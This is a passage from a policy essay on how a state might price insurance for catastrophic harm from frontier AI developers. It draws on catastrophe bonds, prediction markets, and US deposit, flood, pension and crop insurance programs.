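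The bond's price also depends on the event that triggers payment. The bond could pay out when a court awards damages, which is accurate but slow. A measurable trigger, such as an AI system gaining access to resources without authorization, would allow faster payment but might occur without a catastrophe. A trigger based on the whole industry's losses would avoid arguments about which company was responsible, but would give each developer less reason to be careful. The state can use the bond's price to set the premium only if the trigger closely matches the event it has promised to cover.

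A related 2026 proposal for "AI risk bonds" would let each developer define the event that triggers its bond. Auditors would assess the definition and the developer's safety practices, and investors would demand higher returns from developers whose systems seemed dangerous or unpredictable. No one would have to list every possible failure in advance. But if one developer's bond is triggered by a power grid failure and another's by repeated false answers, it would be hard to tell from their prices which developer is more dangerous. A developer could also lower the interest it pays by choosing a clearly defined event that is almost impossible.

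Trout and colleagues doubt that catastrophe bonds can replace detailed inspection, because investors know much less than developers about the risk. Reti and Weil expect developers to publish risk data and accept audits, and they would adjust each coupon using a Catastrophic Risk Index based on safety assessments. That would reward safer developers, but the part of the coupon set by the index would not be evidence of risk independent of those assessments. If the auditors missed a dangerous ability, the coupon would probably be too low.

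Reti and Weil argue that even a failure to sell the bonds would be informative, because it could mean the risk is higher than developers or regulators assumed. It could also mean that investors disliked the trigger or already owned too many AI shares.

### Selling a slice of the state's risk

The state could instead pay private insurers to take on a small share of the indemnity and base its premium on what they charge. If the state is responsible for the $150 billion above the developer's retention, an insurer that takes 1 percent would owe up to $1.5 billion. The insurer would pay one cent of every dollar the state owes in claims, so it would be pricing the same risk the state holds. Developers would also find it harder to lobby for a lower premium.

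Suppose the insurer charges $45 million a year. Multiplying by 100 gives a premium of $4.5 billion for the whole risk, which includes the insurer's costs and extra return. The state should charge only the expected loss, which is $1.5 billion if it makes up a third of the price and $750 million if it makes up a sixth. Having several competing insurers would make an unusually high or low quote easier to spot, but they might all make the same mistake.

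A small slice also gives the insurer little reason to investigate. At a yearly risk of 1 percent, its expected claims are only $15 million a year, which may not justify a team of specialists inside a frontier developer. A 10 percent slice would raise its stake tenfold, but it could then lose up to $15 billion, close to Trout's $20 billion ceiling on commercial cover for one company.

Selling the first few hundred million dollars of losses would be easier, but the resulting price would say much less about a catastrophe. Suppose insurers believe there is a 2 percent yearly chance of a loss above $500 million. One common way to extend such an estimate to larger losses is a power law:

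*P(loss > x) = 2% × ($500 million / x)^α*

The exponent *α* determines how quickly larger losses become rarer. The annual chance of a loss above $200 billion is 0.005 percent (1 in 20,000) if *α* is 1, and 0.1 percent (1 in 1,000) if *α* is 0.5. Both values fit the price of the smaller losses equally well, but the lower value makes the catastrophe that the state would cover 20 times as likely.

### Prediction markets

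A prediction market would avoid the cost of insuring anyone. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if a specified event happens, so a price of one cent suggests a probability of about 1 percent. A market could offer a separate contract for each developer and update the price every day.

Very small probabilities are hard to infer from such prices. If the true risk is 0.1 percent, a contract that pays one dollar is worth a tenth of a cent, and trading fees could easily exceed that. Someone who thinks the price is too high must also tie up almost a dollar to earn a fraction of a cent, so an inflated price might last a long time.

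A developer would have a strong reason to manipulate the market if the price set its fee. In the example, reducing the price from 1 cent to half a cent would save it $750 million a year. If the true risk is 1 percent, the developer would lose an average of half a cent on each contract it sold at the lower price, or $500,000 on 100 million contracts. Its expected losses would match its saving only if other traders bought 150 billion contracts. The state could ban developers from trading, but it would also have to watch their employees, investors and business partners.

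### Events after which nobody could collect

Like an insurer's premium, a prediction market's price leaves out the risk of human extinction. A contract that pays $1 if humanity dies out is worthless even if extinction is certain, because no one would be left to collect. Anyone could therefore sell such contracts for a small profit without ever having to pay.

Catastrophe bonds have the same defect. Investors demand a higher coupon for the risk that they survive but lose their money, and have no financial reason to demand more for the risk that they die. If the yearly risk of a catastrophe were 0.6 percent for one that people survive and 0.4 percent for extinction, the bond price would reflect only the 0.6 percent. A disaster that destroyed courts, banks or the value of the dollar would cause a milder version of the problem, since investors would discount a payment they might not be able to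 collect or spend.

Loans can get around this in principle. A person who expects extinction can borrow money and promise to repay it with extra interest if the world survives. If the normal interest rate is 5 percent and the borrower sees a 1 percent chance of extinction within the year, they would accept a rate of up to about 6.1 percent, because 1.05 ÷ 0.99 is about 1.061. At a 0.1 percent risk, they would accept only about 5.1 percent. A lender's concern about default could easily account for that difference of a tenth of a percentage point from the normal rate.

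AI Frontiers claims that its proposed bonds would also reduce the risk of extinction, which is plausible where the same safeguards prevent both extinction and the catastrophes that the bonds cover. But a developer would earn nothing for a safeguard that prevents only extinction. To reward that safeguard, the state would have to add a separate charge based on a panel's estimate, even though the experts disagree about the probability of extinction.

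## How US deposit insurance prices bank risk

No government has yet charged AI developers for the risk of a catastrophe, but the United States has based banks' deposit insurance premiums on their risk of failure since 1993. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a government agency, repays depositors up to a limit when their bank fails, using a fund that banks pay premiums into. To set each bank's premium, the FDIC has used examiners' ratings, expert rankings and market data at different times.

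For almost sixty years, US deposit insurance premiums did not depend on a bank's risk. When the FDIC began insuring deposits in 1934, the law required it to charge every bank the same rate, initially about 8.3 basis points, or 8.3 cents a year per $100 of deposits. A bank could therefore take more risk without paying more, and other banks' premiums would help cover the losses (Garnett, Henry and colleagues, 2020, *A History of Risk-Based Premiums at the FDIC*).

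In the 1980s bank failures mounted, as did failures of savings and loan associations, which mainly made mortgage loans and had a separate federal insurer. Together they had 530 failures in 1989, according to Money and Banking's *Thoughts on Deposit Insurance*. That year Congress abolished the savings associations' insurer and gave its job to the FDIC. A 1991 law then required the FDIC to base each bank's premium on the risk that bank posed to the insurance fund.

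### Nine categories of bank

The FDIC's first risk-based system combined a bank's capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything, with its CAMELS rating. Examiners give this rating, from 1 (best) to 5, for a bank's capital, assets, management, earnings and liquidity, and since 1996 also for its sensitivity to market risk. Three levels of capital and three bands of ratings produced nine categories, each with its own premium rate. The FDIC included examiners' judgments because they revealed more than financial reports did, and capital ratios because a weak bank could improve them and immediately pay less.

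The categories ranked banks well by risk, but premium rates differed much less than the risks did. The table compares the safest and riskiest groups, with figures from Garnett and colleagues. The failure rates in the first two rows are for banks classified between 1985 and 2000, and those in the last row are for banks classified between 2007 and 2012.

| Period of the rates | Yearly rate, safest group | Yearly rate, riskiest group | Failed within five years, safest group | Failed within five years, riskiest group |
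|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993–1995 | 23 basis points | 31 basis points | 0.77% | 28.84% |
| 1996–2006 | 0 | 27 basis points | 0.77% | 28.84% |
| 2007–2008 | 5 basis points | 43 basis points | 0.51% | 60.60% |

The riskiest banks were about 37 times as likely to fail as the safest, but under the 1993 rates they paid only 35 percent more. The difference in rates was small partly because the fund needed money quickly and most banks were in the safest category, so their rate had to be high. The FDIC also feared that charging the weakest banks the full cost of their risk would make them fail, leaving it with the losses.

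This second reason still applied after the shortage of money ended. Suppose the FDIC loses 10 percent of a bank's deposits when the bank fails. The expected loss for the riskiest group in the last row is then about 6 percent of deposits over five years, or roughly 120 basis points a year, but the FDIC charged 43 basis points.

### Ten years without premiums

The banks' insurance fund reached its legal target of 1.25 percent of insured deposits in 1995. A 1996 law then barred the FDIC from charging well-capitalized, highly rated banks while the fund stayed at or above the target. About 95 percent of banks paid no premiums for roughly ten years. In *Deposit Insurance Pricing*, Shaffer argued that the high rates that had refilled the fund and the drop to almost zero were both overreactions.

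Banks that paid a rate of zero still had some reason to be careful. If a well-capitalized bank's rating fell to 4 or 5, its premium now rose by 17 basis points, compared with 6 under the 1993 rates. But a bank could take considerably more risk without leaving the top category, and the FDIC could not charge it for doing so.

The zero rate also let banks grow without paying premiums. By 2005, more than 1,100 new banks held $262 billion in deposits and had never paid a premium. The system still gave banks some reason to be careful, but no reason to limit how much insured business they did.

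Congress lifted the ban in 2006, and from 2007 even the safest banks paid 5 to 7 basis points. To choose a rate within that range for each small bank, the FDIC needed to predict failures, but very few banks had failed in the preceding years. It therefore built a model to predict a more common event, a downgrade by examiners to a rating of 3 or worse within a year.

The FDIC's downgrade-based method predicted bank failures poorly just before the financial crisis. The FDIC later scored its models on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 means every bank that failed had ranked as riskier than every bank that survived. The downgrade-based method scored 0.35 for predictions made at the end of 2006. Its 2016 replacement scores 0.70 for the same date, but the FDIC built it using hundreds of failures from the crisis itself.

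### The scorecard for large banks

In 2007, the FDIC also began using large banks' debt ratings, which it regarded as a market view of their risk. It dropped them in 2011. Congress had told agencies to stop relying on credit ratings, and in a sample of rated banks, the ratings did not improve the FDIC's predictions.

Since 2011 the FDIC has used one scorecard for banks with at least $10 billion in assets and another for the most complex banks. A performance score measures how well a bank could withstand stress, using examiners' ratings and financial measures such as its holdings of risky assets. A loss severity score estimates how much the FDIC would lose if the bank failed. The FDIC combines the two scores and converts the result into a premium rate.

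The FDIC can also adjust a bank's total score for risks that the scorecard misses, and banks can request adjustments. The FDIC's *Large and Highly Complex Bank Requests for Adjustments to Total Score* describes a bank that complained in 2018 that the scorecard treated its interest-only mortgages as risky even though it had lent conservatively to wealthy borrowers.

Too few large banks had failed for the FDIC to build the scorecard from failures alone, so its staff ranked large banks by their risk at the end of 2009, ranking as riskiest those that had failed or needed significant government support. They then looked for financial measures that would have predicted this ranking up to three years earlier. With 2006 data, the new measures predicted the ranking more than twice as well as the old ones.

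This test was partly circular, because the FDIC was predicting its own staff's opinions. But when it tested the same measures against actual failures and rescues, most still had predictive value.

In 2011 the FDIC also began charging premiums on a bank's total assets minus its tangible equity (roughly the owners' capital), rather than on its domestic deposits. A bank could no longer reduce its premium by replacing deposits with other borrowing.

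### One bank's premium in 2026

Established small banks now pay an initial rate of 5 to 32 basis points, according to the Kansas City Fed. The rate applies to a bank's assets minus its tangible equity. A small bank with $5 billion in assets and $500 million in tangible equity would pay on $4.5 billion, so at an initial rate of 10 basis points its yearly premium would be $4.5 million before adjustments.

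The bank gets a discount if it has issued long-term unsecured debt, because the holders of that debt lose money before the FDIC does. The discount is

*(debt ÷ $4.5 billion) × (40 basis points + initial rate)*

and cannot exceed 5 basis points or half the initial rate, whichever is smaller. With $90 million of such debt, the discount is 2 percent of 50 basis points, or 1 basis point. The bank therefore pays 9 basis points, or $4.05 million a year. Without the debt, it would pay $2.25 million at the lowest initial rate and $14.4 million at the highest.

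In June 2026 the FDIC proposed cutting initial rates by 2 basis points for small banks and 1 for large ones (*Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Assessments Thresholds, Rate Schedules, and Adjustments*, 2026). The threshold for a large bank would rise from $10 billion to $30 billion. A large bank could earn a further discount of up to 1 basis point by showing that it could quickly provide the data needed to sell the bank if it failed, according to National Mortgage News' *FDIC proposes slim resolution plans, lower insurance fees*. The proposal would save banks about $4 billion a year, roughly a third of what they pay, according to Hill's *FDIC Calls For Narrower Resolution Plans, Assessment Cuts* (2026).

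Comments on the proposed rule closed on August 31. The November 27 review in *Bank Regulatory News And Trends* (Hare, Steelman and colleagues, 2026) lists several other FDIC measures but no final version of the rule, so the existing rates probably still apply.

The proposed cut would save the bank in the example $900,000 a year whether it paid the lowest rate or the highest. Like the fixed $1 billion reduction in the earlier AI premium example, it would not change the reward for becoming safer.

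### The guarantee as a put option

The FDIC's ratings show which banks are riskier, but not how much the guarantee of each bank's deposits is worth in dollars. Merton (1977), in *An analytic derivation of the cost of deposit insurance and loan guarantees*, showed how to calculate this by treating the guarantee as a put option on the bank's assets, which gives the bank's owners the right to sell them at a fixed price. If the assets are worth less than the deposits, the owners can walk away, and the insurer takes the assets and repays the depositors. The owners have in effect sold the assets to the insurer for the value of the deposits.

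Its value *G* comes from the standard formula for pricing options, which Craine (1995) restates in *Fairly Priced Deposit Insurance and Bank Charter Policy*. If depositors earn the risk-free interest rate, the formula is

*G = D·N(y + σ√T) − V·N(y)*

*y = ln(D/V) ÷ (σ√T) − σ√T/2*

Here *V* is the market value of the bank's assets, *D* is its insured deposits, and *T* is the number of years until the deposits fall due or the insurer next reviews the bank. The volatility *σ* measures how much the assets' value fluctuates in a year. *N(y)* is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *y*.

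Suppose a bank has $100 billion in assets and $90 billion in deposits, and the insurer will review it in a year. If the bank's asset volatility is 5 percent, the deposit guarantee is worth about $30 million, or 3.3 basis points of deposits. If volatility is 10 percent, the guarantee is worth about $712 million, or 79 basis points. If the insurer charged $30 million and the bank then doubled its volatility to 10 percent, the owners would gain about $682 million at the insurer's expense.

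The result is also sensitive to the assets' value. If they were really worth $95 billion and volatility was 5 percent, the guarantee would be worth about $329 million, eleven times as much as the insurer thought.

Analysts can get the value and volatility of a bank's traded bonds from market prices. If the bank holds loans instead, they can estimate both from its share price. Anthropic has also had a share price since November, but the state could not use it to value its guarantee.

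A deposit insurer loses money when a bank's assets fall below its deposits, and it can't lose more than the deposits it guarantees. A state that indemnified an AI developer would lose money when a model harmed other people, and the damage could be $200 billion regardless of what the developer was worth. The developer's shares might halve because a rival released a better model, without a catastrophe becoming any more likely. Shareholders also can't lose more than their shares are worth, so the share price contains little information about harm beyond that amount. The formula would need a market value and a volatility for the harm itself, which nobody trades.

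### When fair pricing is impossible

Even an insurer that understands the formula may be unable to charge a fair premium. *Is Fairly Priced Deposit Insurance Possible?* (Chan, Greenbaum and Thakor, 1992) considers banks that know more about their risks than the insurer does and can take more risk after it sets their premiums. It also assumes that competition leaves the banks no excess profit and that the insurer does not subsidize deposits.

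The insurer offers a schedule of premiums that depend on the capital each bank reports. Chan and colleagues proved that no such schedule can both reflect risk and give banks a reason to report honestly, unless the insurer is the least risk-averse party in the economy. Other ways of sorting banks also failed.

The problem is easier to see in a similar model by Craine. Suppose a bank's loans would create $10 million of value if it chose them well. Once its insurance premium is fixed, the bank gains by switching to riskier loans that create only $7 million, because the insurer bears part of the losses. An insurer that sets fair premiums expects this and charges for the riskier loans, so the bank gets no subsidy and is $3 million worse off than if it had used only its owners' money. It will accept insured deposits only if they bring in at least $3 million in some other way, for example because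 customers accept low interest in return for convenience. Perfect competition removes that profit, so no bank accepts insured deposits.

The retention menu described earlier had a related problem, because the state could get the riskier developer to reveal its risk only by charging it less than the state expected to pay out on its behalf.

Later economists agreed that lack of information was a serious obstacle but questioned the assumptions about competition and capital. In *Fair pricing of deposit insurance*, Freixas and Rochet (1995) argued that fair pricing becomes possible once banks have a real economic reason to manage deposits. But they found that fair pricing is never desirable, because the insurer can't tell safe banks from risky ones.

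Craine proposed letting institutions that hold only publicly traded assets offer insured accounts. The insurer could see the risk and price it with Merton's formula. Lenders with assets that are hard to value would raise money privately.

Kupiec and O'Brien (1998), in *Deposit Insurance, Bank Incentives, and the Design of Regulatory Policy*, showed that if banks could raise new capital at no cost, they could back all their insured deposits with riskless bonds and would owe no premium. But raising capital is usually expensive, so the best rule would differ for every bank, and regulators would need to know as much about each bank's investments as its managers do. In an example with four hypothetical banks, two could gain by switching to riskier assets even after the insurer had set a fair premium for each bank.

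The impossibility proof assumes there are no excess profits, but a few dominant AI companies may earn them, so the proof does not rule out a fair premium for AI developers. The proposals to back insured accounts with safe assets have no equivalent for AI, because the activity the state would insure is itself the source of the danger. A developer could also weaken its safeguards after the state sets its premium, as a bank can switch to riskier loans.

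### Whether premiums changed what banks did

Limited evidence suggests that risk-based premiums make banks safer. *How Country and Safety-Net Characteristics Affect Bank Risk-Shifting* (Hovakimian, Kane and Laeven, 2002) compared 56 countries during the 1990s. Formal deposit insurance tended to make banks shift more risk onto their guarantors, but less so where premiums varied with risk, coverage had limits, or depositors bore part of the loss. These countries may also have had better bank supervisors, so the premiums may not explain the whole difference.

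The FDIC's 2011 change to the base it uses to calculate banks' insurance premiums provides a better comparison. Garnett and colleagues describe a study of the change by Kreicher, McCauley and McGuire, published by the Bank for International Settlements, an organization of central banks. The study found that after the change, US banks, particularly large ones, relied less on volatile wholesale funding (large-scale borrowing from financial markets) and more on domestic deposits. American branches of foreign banks, which the change did not affect, did not make this shift.

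This is fairly good evidence that banks respond to how a premium is calculated, although other banking rules changed around the same time. It does not show that banks made safer loans to earn a better risk rating. The failure rates in the FDIC's categories show that the FDIC could identify risky banks, but not that charging them more made them safer.

### The 2023 failures

Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in March 2023. On March 12 the Treasury Secretary invoked an exception for risks to the whole financial system, which allowed the FDIC to protect all their depositors, including those with deposits above the insurance limit. A year later the FDIC estimated its losses at $22.5 billion, of which $19.2 billion, or about 85 percent, came from protecting uninsured deposits that it had not promised in advance to cover.

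The law required the FDIC to recover that part from other banks through a special assessment. It charged them 3.36 basis points a quarter on their uninsured deposits, with the first $5 billion exempt. At that rate, a bank with $105 billion in uninsured deposits would pay $33.6 million a quarter, or about $269 million over the planned eight quarters. The FDIC later projected that it would collect $16.9 billion over that period, and it cut the rate for the final quarter to bring collections in line with its September 2025 estimate of the loss.

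The assessment repaid the insurance fund, but the banks that caused the losses had already failed. The surviving banks paid according to the size of their uninsured deposits, not their own risk of failure.

Such a cost is also much easier to spread across the banking industry than across the few AI developers that would bear it under Friedman's proposal for shared residual liability.

### Pricing a handful of AI developers

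An agency could rate AI developers much as the FDIC rates large banks, by having experts rank them and then looking for measurements that predict the ranking. But the FDIC could put banks that had failed or needed rescuing at the bottom of its ranking and later test its measures against those banks, while the agency might wait decades for a comparable case. If five developers each had a 1 percent yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, the first would happen after about 20 years on average, or about 200 years if the chance were 0.1 percent.

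Failed safeguards and near misses would provide evidence much sooner, but the FDIC's experience with downgrades suggests that a model based on a more common event can perform poorly just before a disaster.

The system that supplies information for the ratings would be easier to copy. Banks file standardized financial reports every quarter and examiners inspect the banks, so the FDIC doesn't depend on a bank's own estimate of its chance of failing. The government could likewise require AI developers to file disclosures in a standard format and send inspectors to check them. Building such a system would take time, but it wouldn't require data from past catastrophes.

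An agency that indemnified AI developers would probably undercharge the most dangerous one, as the FDIC undercharges the weakest banks. If the correct premium would bankrupt a company, officials might lower it to save jobs or keep a popular service running. In addition to premiums, banking law requires supervisors to take increasingly strict action as a bank's capital falls. The AI agency would need a similar power to restrict or stop training when a developer's risk became too high.

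A long period without a catastrophe would create pressure to lower every developer's premium, because developers could cite the growing fund as proof that they were paying too much. Community banks have made this argument for years. Their trade association, the ICBA, says in *FDIC proposes reducing DIF assessments for community banks* that it has long sought lower rates once the deposit fund reaches its legal minimum, now 1.35 percent of insured deposits. If an AI agency had to lower premiums, it could at least cut every developer's premium by the same dollar amount.

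## How politics lowered premiums for flood, pension and crop insurance

Congress has let the FDIC vary premiums with a bank's risk, except during the decade when most banks paid nothing. It has kept tighter control over what people pay in three other public programs, which insure homes against floods, workers against the failure of their pension plans, and farmers against bad harvests. Stetler cites flood and crop insurance as precedents for federal reinsurance of AI, but they are less encouraging as precedents for pricing.

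### Flood insurance

The National Flood Insurance Program has 4.55 million policies, provides over $1.3 trillion of cover and collects about $4.6 billion a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA Review Council Recommendations for the National Flood Insurance Program* (2026). Congress created it in 1968 because private insurers knew too little about flood risk to sell cover profitably. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which runs the program, has to keep it solvent and its premiums affordable.

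For decades, the government usually chose to keep flood insurance affordable over charging premiums that matched the risk. GAO's *Flood Insurance* (2023), a report by Congress's auditors, describes two discounts. Owners of homes built before FEMA had mapped the local flood risk paid a subsidized rate. If a new map moved a home into a more dangerous zone, the owner could keep the old price, which was known as grandfathering.

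FEMA's pricing method was also crude. It charged the same for $250,000 of cover on a $250,000 house as on a $5 million house, although a fairly minor flood could do that much damage to the expensive one. FEMA could not tell how large its discounts were, because it lacked elevation data for many of the homes that received them. In September 2021 it believed that 22 percent of policies were priced below their full risk. By the end of 2022, the estimate under a better method was 66 percent.

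Despite its low premiums, the National Flood Insurance Program mostly covered its costs until 2005, when Hurricane Katrina and other storms struck. It borrowed $16.6 billion from the Treasury in the following fiscal year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Flood Insurance Program Borrowing Authority* (2026). In 2017 it reached its borrowing limit of $30.4 billion, and Congress cancelled $16 billion of the debt so that FEMA could pay claims from Hurricanes Harvey, Irma and Maria. FEMA borrowed another $6.1 billion two weeks later.

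The National Flood Insurance Program now owes $22.5 billion. Current policyholders pay about $619 million a year in interest, roughly 13 percent of the program's revenue. GAO blames the debt largely on the discounts that Congress required and doubts that FEMA will ever repay it. Repaying it over 30 years would have required a 60 percent surcharge on every policy in the first year, which could have driven away the policyholders needed to repay the debt.

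Congress tried to bring flood insurance premiums closer to the actual risk with the Biggert-Waters Act of 2012, which began to phase out many of the discounts and set up a reserve fund. Homeowners who faced steep increases protested, and in 2014 Congress restored grandfathering and slowed the increases. To recover part of the cost, it added a yearly surcharge of $25 for primary residences and $250 for other properties. Owners who already pay the full-risk price also pay the surcharge, so they help fund other people's discounts.

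### One policy's path to its full price

In October 2021 FEMA introduced Risk Rating 2.0, which sets each building's premium using its location, structure and rebuilding cost, along with computer simulations of floods. New customers pay the full-risk price immediately, but the law limits increases for most existing customers to 18 percent a year.

In GAO's example, a homeowner had been paying a premium of $1,017, and the full-risk premium is $2,200. The table continues the example with the full-risk premium held constant.

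| Year under the new method | Premium | Discount |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,200 | $1,000 |
| 2 | $1,416 | $784 |
| 3 | $1,671 | $529 |
| 4 | $1,972 | $228 |
| 5 | $2,200 | none |

The owner pays about $2,540 less than the full-risk price over the first four years. If the full-risk premium rose by 3 percent a year, the discount would last a year longer. Other charges, which do not properly reflect risk, add $288 to the first year's bill.

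Many policies are still far below their full price. About 9 percent needed increases of 300 percent or more, and GAO estimated that 95 percent of policies would not reach their full price until 2037. It put the total shortfall at $26.7 billion. Limiting annual increases to 25 percent for every policy would reduce the shortfall to $18 billion, while a 9 percent limit, which some members of Congress had proposed, would raise it to $69 billion.

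Opposition to the new prices is strongest where the old prices most understated the risk. The five states on the Gulf of Mexico have 61 percent of the policies, and theirs were among the most underpriced. Louisiana led ten states in a lawsuit against FEMA in 2023. That year, a letter released by the Office of Senator Cassidy (2023), a Louisiana Republican, called for "flexibility with respect to actuarial niceties". The Advocate's *Louisiana lawmakers pan GAO report on FEMA flood insurance pricing* reports that Troy Carter, a Louisiana Democrat, accused FEMA of abandoning its duty to provide affordable insurance. Frank (2026) reports in *Trump administration fights Republican effort to lower flood insurance costs* that the administration has nevertheless defended the flood policy it inherited.

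The complaints about affordability have a basis in fact. A policy now costs about $1,100 a year, about 90 percent more than five years ago, and the program has lost about 500,000 policies in that time, according to an Associated Press analysis reported in El Diario NY's *El seguro federal contra inundaciones sube 90% y millones quedan expuestos* (2026). One man in Lake Charles, Louisiana, cancelled his policy after the premium rose from about $900 to $4,000, reasoning that his house had flooded only once in 50 years. If it floods again, he may need federal disaster aid, so charging the correct price may not save the government the whole loss.

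Discounts are a wasteful way to help poor owners, though, because rich owners get them too. GAO estimated that the discounts would cost $3.9 billion in 2023, while help based on income would cost between $585 million and $2 billion in its first year.

### Pension insurance

The Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation (PBGC), a government corporation, insures about 30 million people in private pension plans that promise a fixed monthly benefit. If an employer fails and leaves its plan short of money, PBGC takes over the plan and pays the benefits up to a legal maximum. A separate PBGC program covers multiemployer plans, which several companies fund under agreements with unions.

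Congress sets the premiums for pension insurance. In 2026 a single-employer plan pays $111 for each participant, plus $52 for every $1,000 by which its assets fall short of the benefits workers have earned. The charge for the shortfall cannot exceed $751 per participant, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation (PBGC)* (2026).

The formula accounts for how much PBGC might lose if an employer failed, but not for how likely the employer is to fail. Suppose two companies each have 10,000 participants and a $100 million shortfall. Each pays $1.11 million for its participants and $5.2 million for its shortfall, or $6.31 million a year. Suppose also that one has a 0.1 percent chance of failing each year, the other has a 10 percent chance, and PBGC would have to cover the whole shortfall. PBGC's expected annual loss is then $100,000 on the safer company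 and $10 million on the riskier one. The safer company pays 63 times the expected loss, while the riskier one pays less than two-thirds of it.

The maximum charge weakens the formula further, because once the shortfall exceeds about $14,400 per participant, the employer pays nothing extra for a larger one. An AI premium with the same design would depend on the size of the loss the state had promised to cover, but would use the same probability of catastrophe for every developer.

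Multiemployer plans pay $40 per participant, with no charge for a shortfall. In the 2014 fiscal year, the insurance program's deficit jumped from $8.3 billion to $42.4 billion because several large plans came close to insolvency. The deficit reached $65.2 billion in 2019. The program collected $426 million in premiums in 2025. At that rate, it would take about 153 years to cover the 2019 deficit, even without interest.

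Under the 1974 law that created the Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation (PBGC), the federal government is not liable for the corporation's debts, but in 2021 Congress offered troubled multiemployer plans grants from general tax revenue. By May 2026 PBGC had approved about $77.9 billion for 161 plans covering 1.8 million people, or roughly $43,000 per person.

The grants also cover more than the insurance does. PBGC guarantees a member of a multiemployer plan with 30 years of service at most $12,870 a year, but the grants are large enough to pay full benefits until 2051. Low premiums therefore did not limit what taxpayers paid.

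The single-employer program has the opposite problem. It was in deficit from 2002 to 2017 but had a surplus of $62.2 billion by September 2025, according to PBGC's *FY 2025 Annual Report*. Good investment returns and higher premiums contributed. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Academy Highlights Potential Benefits of Congress Revising Currently Mandated PBGC Single-Employer Premium* (2026) argues that premiums are now far out of proportion to the risk and discourage employers from offering these pensions. PBGC's surplus approaches the $85 billion combined shortfall of all the single-employer plans it insures, and most of those plans will never need its help.

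Employers have asked for relief, and the American Benefits Council's *Just a Minute! on the PBGC's Annual Report* (2026) proposes temporarily suspending premiums. Congress has so far only frozen the $52 rate in 2022, according to Chief Investment Officer's *PBGC Unveils 2026 Premiums With Modest Adjustments*. One likely reason it has not gone further is that a cut would count as new spending in the federal budget, and Congress has several times raised the premiums to offset the cost of other programs. Political control can therefore push a premium too high as well as too low, depending on how the revenue serves the people who set the premium.

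### Crop insurance

Federal crop insurance pays farmers when their yields or revenues fall below a guaranteed level. Private companies sell the policies, and the government reinsures the companies and helps pay their costs. By law, total premiums must be high enough to cover expected claims, but taxpayers pay a little over 60 percent of the premiums on average. These subsidies alone cost roughly $10 billion a year. Farm groups have defended them for decades, and the insurers benefit too, since cheaper policies are easier to sell.

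The crop insurance subsidy is deliberate, whereas the old flood insurance prices often hid a subsidy. An official can look up the full price of a crop policy and how much of it the farmer and the taxpayer each pay. FEMA could not look up the same figures for many of its flood policies until Risk Rating 2.0.

A percentage subsidy weakens the incentive to avoid risk even when the full premium is correct. Suppose premiums match expected claims of $40 an acre on risky land and $20 on safer land. A farmer who pays 40 percent of the premium pays $16 an acre on the risky land and $8 on the safer land. Choosing the safer land therefore lowers expected claims by $20 an acre but saves the farmer only $8.

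The same would happen with AI. If taxpayers paid 60 percent of the premium in the earlier example, the $400 million safety measures would save the developer only $330 million ($180 million on its premium and $150 million in its own expected losses), so it would not buy them. With a fixed subsidy of $900 million, which would cost taxpayers the same at the outset, the measures would still save the developer the full $600 million.

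The subsidies appear to have led farmers to plant slightly more. Goodwin, Vandeveer and Deal estimated in 2004 that a 30 percent fall in premiums would increase the acreage of the crops they studied by between 0.2 and 1.1 percent. Yu, Smith and Sumner found in 2018 that a 10 percent increase in the premium subsidy raised a crop's acreage in a county by about 0.43 percent. AI developers might respond more strongly, because a $1.5 billion premium could determine whether a training run is worth doing.

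### Would AI developers win discounts?

A discount usually lasts when its recipients each gain a lot and the people paying for it each lose little. The owner in the flood example saves about $2,540, while the $26.7 billion shortfall comes to about $80 per American, spread over 27 years. The Gulf states also have ten senators to defend their residents' discounts.

AI developers would have even more reason to lobby. If five developers each owed $1.5 billion a year and persuaded Congress to halve the rate, each would save $750 million a year, and the government would lose about $11 per American. Five companies are also much easier to organize than millions of homeowners, and each could lobby separately for a better risk rating.

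Frontier AI developers could not argue as convincingly as homeowners that they can't afford the premiums. Anthropic's cash in September would have covered a $1.5 billion annual premium for almost 88 years. Smaller developers could argue that they can't afford it, and large ones might well support a general discount on their behalf. A rich developer would more likely argue that the premium helps foreign rivals, which officials would find harder to check than a homeowner's income.

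The rarity of losses would matter more for AI than for floods. If each of the five developers has a 1 percent yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of ten years without one is about 61 percent. By then the developers would have paid $75 billion in premiums. PBGC's smaller surplus has already led to calls to suspend premiums, yet $75 billion is only half of what the state might owe after a single catastrophe. Trout's plan to spend the fees on research would at least avoid building up a fund that developers could cite when arguing for lower premiums.

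A developer could also pay less through discounts, without any change in the headline rate. FEMA gives discounts of 5 to 45 percent to residents of communities that take steps against flooding, and people in other communities pay more to fund them. GAO found that only four of the eligible activities reduce the potential damage to homes that FEMA already insures. Fifteen others, such as providing public information, do not. An AI agency could make the same mistake by giving developers discounts for publishing safety plans or sponsoring conferences.

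### Protecting the price

Automatic increases spare politicians from voting for a higher premium. PBGC's charge per participant for single-employer plans rises with average wages, and it went from $106 to $111 in 2026. But the multiemployer premium also rises automatically, and it was never close to high enough. Indexing adjusts a premium for inflation and wage growth, but it doesn't correct for a risk that the original price left out.

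Limits on premium increases would be much more harmful for AI than for floods. If a developer's risk doubled every year but the law allowed its premium to rise by only 18 percent a year, a premium that was correct at the start would cover 59 percent of the expected payout after one year and about 7 percent after five. If Congress wanted to protect developers from sudden bills, a rebate fixed in advance that shrank over time would be safer.

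Independent actuaries can show that a premium is wrong, but they cannot make Congress change it. GAO recommended that FEMA publish a yearly report on whether its premiums cover the risk, and the Department of Homeland Security agreed. Actuaries' complaints about pension premiums have not yet led to a cut. Experts also disagree so widely about AI risk that a developer could probably find a respectable one to support a lower premium.

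Making Congress pay for any premium discount when it grants it would help. FEMA's 2024 budget request asked for an annual payment to cover the gap between discounted and full-risk premiums. If an AI law required such payments, Congress could still cut developers' premiums, but it would have to find the money that year instead of leaving the cost to whoever was in office after a disaster.

Trout's proposed sunset clause would give Congress regular opportunities to correct the price, but its record on the flood program suggests that it might not take them. Congress has extended that program more than 35 times since 2017 without a comprehensive reform. The latest extension runs until December 11, according to *National Flood Insurance Program Extended Through Dec. 11* (2026), a notice from the National Association of Home Builders. An AI law could instead make the agency's latest full-risk price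 take effect automatically if Congress misses the deadline.

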